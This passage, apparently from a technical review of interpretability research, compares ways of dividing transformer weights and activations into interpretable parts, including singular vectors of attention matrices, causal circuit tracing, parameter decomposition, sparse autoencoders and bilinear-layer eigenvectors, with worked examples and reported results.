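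With some exceptions, subtracting a signal reduced this difference, and adding the signal again increased the difference. Stronger connections generally had larger effects. For the illustrated connections into mover head 10.0, the selected directions had larger effects than the random ones. The control matches the number of directions but not the length of the vector removed. If the earlier head wrote little along the random directions, removing them would have little effect for that reason alone.

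A fall in attention would have been weak evidence, because the researchers chose the directions for their contribution to the attention score. The effect on the model's answer is a more independent test, and it did not always match the effect on attention. Subtracting signals at the input of mover head 9.6 reduced its attention as expected, but made the correct name more likely relative to the other name. When the researchers removed the same signals at their source, so that all later heads lost them, performance fell. A direction can therefore appear to help or hinder the task depending on where researchers make the edit.

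The edits were small, with a cosine generally above 0.999 between the residual stream vectors before and after an edit, measured at the later head's input. The edited vector may still be one the model would not normally encounter, because a cosine of 0.999 allows a sideways shift of 4.5 per cent of the vector's length, which may be large compared with the usual variation along that direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that common interventions often push a model's internal vectors outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others activate pathways that are normally dormant.

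### A causal definition of a signal

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, replaced the rule for separating signal from noise with a causal question. For a head that attends to a token, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace (as stated in their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*).

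To simplify the problem, the researchers worked with relative attention, which is the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. A token that receives more than an equal share of the attention must have positive relative attention, so reducing relative attention to zero guarantees that the token receives no more than an equal share, which is 1/15 when there are 15 tokens. Because relative attention is linear, the researchers could divide it exactly among singular vectors and earlier components.

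They found that the subspaces were consistently small and that intervening on the signals affected the model's performance. They also found signals that control attention sinks, which are tokens that a head attends to by default. A direction shown in a heatmap may therefore keep a head inactive rather than carry information about the text.

### Learning which directions to keep

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used an optimiser to choose the directions. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of attention heads and the input and output matrices of feed-forward layers, and gave each singular direction a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the direction at full strength.

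They first folded the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its result, into the weight matrices. This is possible because

W x + b = [b W] [1; x]

The matrix on the right has an extra column for the bias, and the input has an extra entry that always equals 1. The layer computes the same result, but its singular vectors can change. Suppose W is [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and b is (0, 3). Without the bias, the strongest output direction is the first axis, with strength 2. With the bias, it is the second axis, with strength 3.16. The matching input direction is (0.95, 0, 0.32), which depends mostly on the constant, its first entry.

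The singular directions also depend on the choice of constant. Using 10 instead of 1 and dividing the bias by 10 leaves the layer's output unchanged, but the strengths become 2 and 1.04, so the first axis is again the strongest. Anyone comparing singular directions between two studies needs to know whether and how each included the biases.

To train the mask, Ahmad and colleagues minimised

difference from the original predictions + λ × sum of the mask values

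The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the masked and original models assign the same probabilities to the next token. The number λ sets how strongly training favours small masks. For OV and feed-forward matrices, the researchers replaced the masked-out part of the signal instead of deleting it. They ran a second prompt with a slightly different wording that called for a different answer, and mixed the two inputs along each direction:

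m × original input + (1 − m) × altered input

A direction with a mask value of zero carries information from the altered prompt. This is a stricter test than deletion, because the direction can push the model towards the wrong answer. Replacing the information also keeps the inputs closer to normal ones than deleting it would, although a blend of two prompts may still be unlike any real prompt. In QK matrices, the group scaled the directions down instead, because mixing the two prompts there could produce misleading attention scores.

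The researchers tested the method on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, predicting gendered pronouns and predicting a number greater than a given one. They report that sparse masks closely reproduced the original predictions and that, in the indirect-object task, directions in the heads already known to be involved received higher mask values than those in other heads. They also found that scaling certain directions could shift predictions between "he" and "she". The masks are evidence that a small set of directions is sufficient for these tasks. The scaling experiments show that some directions can control the output, but not that the model mainly relies on them.

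### Finding structure or selecting a subset

A mask trained to preserve behaviour can omit directions that the model uses. Suppose two directions make equal contributions and the task needs only one. Keeping either at full strength gives the same training loss as keeping both at half strength, so the objective doesn't determine which solution training finds. If one direction is slightly more useful, training will favour it, and the other will look irrelevant even though the original model uses both.

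Research on whole attention heads suggests that this is a practical problem. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained similar masks over the heads of language models and found several small sets of heads that were each sufficient for a task. A head's role also depended on which other heads were present. There are many more singular directions than heads, so a mask over them has more freedom. The method of Ahmad and colleagues would have about 37,000 mask values to adjust if applied to every head and feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small.

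Training the mask repeatedly from different starting values would show whether it selects the same directions each time. Removing only the selected directions would test whether the model depends on them. To test whether singular vectors are a better choice than other directions, a researcher could randomly rotate the basis within each head, leaving the head's function unchanged, and train a new mask. If the new mask kept just as few directions, the sparsity would come from the optimiser. If it kept many more, that would be evidence that the singular vectors reflect how the model's computation is divided.

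### Different prompts, different directions

The causal method of 2025 also selected more signals than necessary. Suppose a head gives three tokens scores of 5, 4 and 0. The second token receives 27 per cent of the attention, already less than an equal share. But its relative attention, which is its score minus the mean of the other two, is still 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the method would keep removing signals.

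*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a revised method, ACC++. The method treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular vector as a separate candidate signal. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the actual attention weight, then removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The table gives the average circuit sizes for the indirect-object task.

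| Model | Components, 2025 method | Components, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

In Gemma-2 2B, ACC++ reduced the number of connections by 97 per cent, and removing the remaining signals still stopped the heads from attending as they had. A circuit can therefore pass a causal test even if most of its parts are unnecessary. ACC++ removes signals greedily, so its circuits may not be the smallest possible. They are also incomplete, because the method does not trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal.

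Most of the signals used a single singular vector. Because the method considers no other directions, this alone does not show that singular vectors are the right units. Franco and colleagues found evidence that a head's singular vectors tend to align with the features relevant to it, provided the model represents those features linearly, which is one reason to prefer singular vectors. In the new study, removing subsets of signals often measurably affected the model's answers, while the edited vectors kept a cosine of about 0.99 with the originals.

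The group also asked a language model to describe each signal based on text that strongly activated it, then tested whether the description fitted such text better than random text. Descriptions passed for 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. A description only has to do reliably better than chance to pass, so it may still be vague or partly wrong. The researchers call the interpretations suggestive.

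ACC++ traces a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to whether the correct name came first or second, while in Pythia-160M they clustered by the wording of the sentence. Mover head 9.9 took part in both GPT-2 clusters but received very different signals. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it with a signal that the automatic description called "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, head 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. The head's weights are the same for every prompt, so a heatmap would show both sets of directions together without showing which set a given prompt uses.

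Token position also complicates heatmaps of QK matrices. Pythia and Gemma encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, so the attention score depends on the distance between tokens as well as on the weights. Merullo and colleagues could not calculate query and key composition scores for such models. Franco, Rohr and colleagues solved this by applying the rotation to the token vectors, which leaves one fixed QK matrix per head. This works when the researcher has a prompt, but a heatmap of the fixed matrix alone leaves out the effect of distance.

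The group found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Circuits for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. The circuits shared many components, but the signals between those components were often language-specific. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike (correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 for two measures of linguistic distance), though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

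## Comparison with other ways of dividing a network

Removing a singular direction can show that a model depends on it, but not that the direction is a good place to divide the network. Dividing a network into singular-vector groups assumes that parts are orthogonal, that a matrix has no more parts than dimensions, that the nonlinearity can be ignored, and that weights can be divided without looking at data. Other decompositions each drop at least one of these assumptions, so they help to test whether the division is a good one.

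| Method | What it divides | What it optimises | Must parts be orthogonal? | Does it need data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | One weight matrix | Smallest error for a given number of parts | Yes | No |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | A model's weight matrices | Few parts needed per input, with the rest removable | No | Yes |
| Neighbour distance minimisation | Activations (a layer's intermediate results) | Subspaces that are as independent as possible | Between subspaces, but not within them | Yes |
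| Sparse autoencoders matched across layers | Activations at several places | Accurate reconstruction from few features | No | For training, not for matching |
| Eigenvectors of bilinear layers | A layer's effect on one output direction | Smallest error for a given number of parts | Yes, for each output direction | Only to find output directions in deeper models |

No published work appears to compare the parts these methods find with the singular vectors of the same weight matrices. The closest comparison is a test of neighbour distance minimisation against the principal directions of activations.

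### Weight components that can be removed

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, research led by the interpretability company Goodfire, uses adversarial parameter decomposition to express each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components plus a small remainder. Each component reads along one direction and writes along another, like a term of the SVD. But the components need not be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. The researchers liken the method to an SVD that also accounts for what happens later in the network.

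A small example shows why orthogonality matters. Suppose a matrix has two components. One reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 0), and the other reads along (0.6, 0.8) and writes along (0, 1):

W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

The SVD's output directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which mix the outputs of the two components. On the input (0, 1), only the second component is active, and the output is (0, 0.8). The two SVD terms contribute (0.4, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.4), so removing either one would make the output wrong. On the input (0.8, −0.6), only the first component is active, but both SVD terms are again needed. The two components and the two SVD terms both sum to W, so we can justify preferring one pair only by looking at the inputs.

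Goodfire's method tests which components it can remove on each input. A second network predicts how important each component is at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training favours low values and checks them by scaling components down. A component with importance 0.3 can be scaled to anywhere between 0.3 and 1 times its full strength, and the model's predictions should hardly change under any permitted combination of scalings. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses some chosen at random and others that an optimiser chooses to change the predictions as much as possible. This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant components at once. If two components cancel each other, removing both does no harm but removing only one does, so both count as important.

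The learned masks of Ahmad and colleagues select from fixed singular directions, whereas here training also chooses the directions.

The researchers decomposed 24 matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 components, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position. In one attention layer, some components responded to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and others to newlines. Most query and key components had weight in all six heads, so analyzing one head at a time, as most research on singular vectors of attention does, would split these components up.

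The group also built a table similar to an overlap matrix. For each pair of query and key components, it gives the strength of their interaction in each head at each distance between tokens. One pair interacted strongly at short distances, which helps several heads attend to recent tokens. They computed the table almost entirely from the weights, but they needed data to find the usual sign of each component's activation. Without that sign, they could not tell whether a pair raises or lowers attention. A heatmap of absolute cosines doesn't show this either.

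The decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. The original model's loss was 2.71, and keeping only the components with nonzero importance raised it to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute. In the adversarial test, which searched for damaging combinations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Deleting all the weight matrices gives a divergence of about 67. The researchers argue that complete robustness would be undesirable, but the method's central requirement holds only against a fairly weak search.

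The comparison was with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer while using few active features. With each method's usual training, parameter decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched.

The methods differed more in a test of how many parts they use. Increasing the number of available components eightfold left about 6,500 to 7,000 in use, while transcoders used nearly all their extra capacity. This suggests that the number of components in use depends more on the network than on the number the researcher makes available. Clustering with a preset number of groups does not provide this evidence.

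Rank-one components also share a weakness with singular vectors. Some of the components seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the reading direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

### How many components are available

In an online discussion of the method's predecessor, stochastic parameter decomposition, a critic argued that it could not split an n-by-m matrix into more components than the larger of n and m. By this argument, it could not find a component for each concept in a feed-forward layer that expands 100 dimensions to 200 and works on 500 concepts at once.

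A defender replied that the method has no such limit, and reported a preliminary finding of far more active components than that in a matrix from a tiny language model. The limit doesn't follow from algebra either, since the three features at 120 degrees in the earlier toy example give three rank-one components that add up to a matrix of rank two. The SVD does have a limit, lower than the one the critic proposed. It returns at most 100 pairs of directions for a 100-by-200 matrix.

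The critic and the defender also disagreed about what the method should return when a network applies one linear map to everything it receives. The method may leave that map whole. The critic thought this was a failure, because many matrices that write from feed-forward layers to the residual stream might go unexplained. The defender thought it was the right result for such matrices, because giving each concept its own output component would add a lot of noise to the network's computation.

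The 2026 results don't settle how often a matrix needs more components than its rank. Each of the 24 matrices has at most 768 pairs of singular vectors, or 18,432 in total, and the decomposition used fewer than 10,000 components. In the second attention layer, the query, key, value and output matrices used 15, 48, 226 and 97 components. For these matrices, being able to use overlapping directions seems to have mattered more than being able to use additional ones. Totals for whole layers don't show whether any other matrix used more than 768 components.

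### Subspaces based on use

A partition can start from activations instead of weights. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, begin with features that never occur together, such as "the previous word is 'the'" and "the previous word is 'under'". A network can store such features in superposition in a small subspace with little interference. Features that often occur together would interfere more, so the network benefits from storing them in orthogonal directions.

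The first experiment used a toy network trained to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature from each group was present at a time. After training, features from different groups were orthogonal, while those in the same group overlapped. Singular vectors could span the two subspaces but could not match all 20 features in each.

Neighbour distance minimisation looks for such subspaces without knowing the features. It rotates the activations, divides the new coordinates into blocks, and measures how far each activation is from its nearest neighbour within each block. Suppose three features lie in a horizontal plane and two on the vertical axis, with at most one from each group present at a time. The activations' projections onto the horizontal plane fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. If a block instead combines one horizontal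 axis with the vertical one, the projections spread over a plane and their nearest neighbours are further away. Training therefore adjusts the rotation to reduce these distances. It also merges blocks that still carry a lot of information about each other. In the toy network, this almost perfectly recovered the two groups.

Huang and Hahn then tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information whose role earlier circuit research had established, such as the previous token and the position of a name. They replaced the activations in one subspace at a time with those from another prompt. They measured how concentrated the effects were with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one subspace has nearly all of the effect.

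| Partition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal directions, strongest in the smallest subspaces | 0.38 |
| Principal directions, weakest in the smallest subspaces | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

Principal directions are the singular vectors of a table of centred activations. Their low scores are evidence against forming groups by sorting orthogonal directions by strength, but the singular vectors of a weight matrix can be quite different, and the test did not include them. The comparison also favours the new method, because all the baselines had to use its subspace sizes and the researchers chose its settings using results from these same tests. Even so, the clusters of sparse-autoencoder features had more concentrated effects in two of the five tests before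 adjustment for subspace size or variance.

Experiments on larger models gave similar evidence. Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict facts a model learned in training, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model can then copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, changing one 256-dimensional subspace affected recall but not copying, and changing a 64-dimensional one affected copying but not recall. The baselines mostly affected both. The search starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it can't isolate a variable that occupies only a few.

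If these subspaces are the right units, each heatmap cell should compare two subspaces by their principal angles rather than compare two individual directions. Huang and Hahn propose finding the subspaces from activations, then using the weights to see which ones each head reads from and writes to. This would also reduce the problem of sorting creating blocks, because the groups would not come from the same weights that the heatmap displays.

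### Matching learned features across layers

Sparse autoencoders learn directions from activations without requiring them to be orthogonal. An encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a nonlinear function that sets weak features to zero. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

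In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. To compare two places in the model, they calculated the cosine between every pair of decoder directions and kept the best match for each feature. If a feature in the residual stream matches one from the previous layer, it probably persisted. If it matches only a feature in the output of the attention or feed-forward block, that block may have created it. Linking these matches across layers gives a graph of how a feature develops.

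The full table of cosines between decoder directions resembles an overlap matrix, but its bright cells mean something different. In an overlap matrix, the singular vectors are orthogonal, so the squared cosines in a row add up to at most one. If one cosine is 0.9, no other in that row can exceed 0.44. Decoder directions can overlap, so a feature may have a cosine of 0.9 with several others. The table also compares written directions with other written directions, rather than with the directions a later layer reads. A high cosine therefore shows that similar directions exist in both places, but not that a component reads the first and produces the second.

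Chance alone cannot explain the high cosines, since the largest of 16,000 cosines with random directions in 2,304 dimensions would be only about 0.08. To test whether the matches were causal, the group removed a matched feature from the activations and checked whether the later feature switched off. Removing the best match was much more effective than removing one chosen at random from the top five, so even small differences in cosine helped indicate which earlier feature the later one depended on. When several earlier features were active, removing only one had less effect.

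The removal test compared different ways of matching autoencoder features, using three layers and 35 texts. It supports cosine as a measure when the directions are already good candidates for features. The test did not include singular vectors, so it gives no reason to expect cosine to work for them too.

### Eigenvectors that include the nonlinearity

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, bring the nonlinearity into the decomposition by changing the network. A bilinear layer multiplies its input by two matrices, A and B, then multiplies the results entry by entry:

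g(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Bx)

A third matrix usually maps g(x) to the layer's output. Every output is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any chosen output direction, the researchers can collect the coefficients in a symmetric matrix Q, whose eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i give the exact output along that direction:

x^T Q x = λ1 (v1 · x)² + λ2 (v2 · x)² + …

The eigenvectors for one output direction are orthogonal, but those for different output directions may overlap. Researchers can compute them without example inputs but must supply the output direction.

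They trained small bilinear networks on handwritten digits and used each digit's output score as the direction. The top eigenvectors often looked like strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a handful per digit hardly reduced accuracy. Top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In another task, the label depended on whether an image resembled a hidden target image or its negative. A single eigenvector dominated and matched the target. Because the researchers knew the target, this match is stronger evidence than an eigenvector that merely looks meaningful.

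Exactness does not guarantee that each eigenvector is a feature. Suppose an output responds only when two features are both present, so that it equals x1 x2. The eigendecomposition gives

x1 x2 = ¼ (x1 + x2)² − ¼ (x1 − x2)²

As in the earlier example of a head with two query and two key features, the eigenvectors are the normalised sum and difference, so neither matches a single feature. The group found a similar pattern in a six-layer language model, in an example they say they cherry-picked. The feature responds to a negation such as "not" together with an expectation of negative words, and two eigenvectors stood out, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. An expectation of negative words alone activates both about equally, and their contributions cancel. Adding a negation strengthens the positive contribution. The circuit is easy to understand from the two eigenvectors together, but labelling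 them separately would be misleading.

They also tested many features in three bilinear language models, taking the output directions from sparse autoencoders. When a feature was active, one eigenvector predicted its strength with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. These results depend on data because the autoencoders are trained on it.

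When no output directions are available, Pearce and colleagues can flatten all the interactions in a layer into one matrix and take its SVD, as they did for a digit classifier. This SVD includes the layer's multiplication, whereas an ordinary heatmap decomposes A and B separately and so doesn't show which readings the layer multiplies together. They do not measure how much the directions from this SVD differ from those of the separate decompositions. Their exact method applies only to bilinear layers, and most language models use other nonlinearities. They also expect orthogonality to make eigenvectors harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large.

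### Connections that do nothing or do harm

A strong connection may have no useful function, even when the parts are well chosen. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) defines interference weights as connections that link interpretable components through the residual stream but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

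They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They used a transcoder for the feed-forward layer and calculated the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores. These weights cannot vary independently. For example, the direct connections from 4,096 input tokens to 4,096 output tokens have nearly 17 million weights, but only about 2.1 million numbers determine them.

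The researchers measured two properties of each connection. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, this is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability the model gives the token. Its helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove it, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness.

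The formula shows why large weights may not matter. If two sources are equally active, a weight of 3 towards a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045. A weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

In the model, for example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favoured the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight was about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights, and its small effect was harmful. But in a feature for Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and easy to understand. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes.

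Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the connections raised the loss by about 0.01 nats per token, from 3.38, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Choosing which connections to remove by size instead raised the loss far more at the same level of pruning. Nearly all of the most effective connections were helpful, but the less effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

The pruned model was still not simple. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness, though many estimates were too close to zero to be certain. About 2.4 per cent of connections would account for 90 per cent of the total benefit in the sample, but that is still around eight million connections in a one-layer model. The researchers suspect that choosing better parts would help more than improving the pruning method.

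A bright cell in a singular-vector heatmap shows that a signal along one direction would reach another if nothing else interfered. It represents a circuit link only if real inputs produce that signal and the rest of the network does not cancel its effect. In the tiny model, a feature for newlines got its largest positive weights from token positions, but a second path through attention almost cancelled them. A heatmap of the first path alone would have highlighted connections that explain little about when the feature is active. Some small weights were also helpful, so a partition that labels dark cells as noise could discard part of a circuit.

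These percentages describe connections between tokens and learned features, so they don't predict what share of bright cells in a singular-vector heatmap are interference. To measure that share, a researcher could remove the signal behind one cell at a time and measure the change in loss over a large body of text. The learned weight components that parameter decomposition finds would need the same test, because the Transformer Circuits Thread researchers expect similar interference between them.
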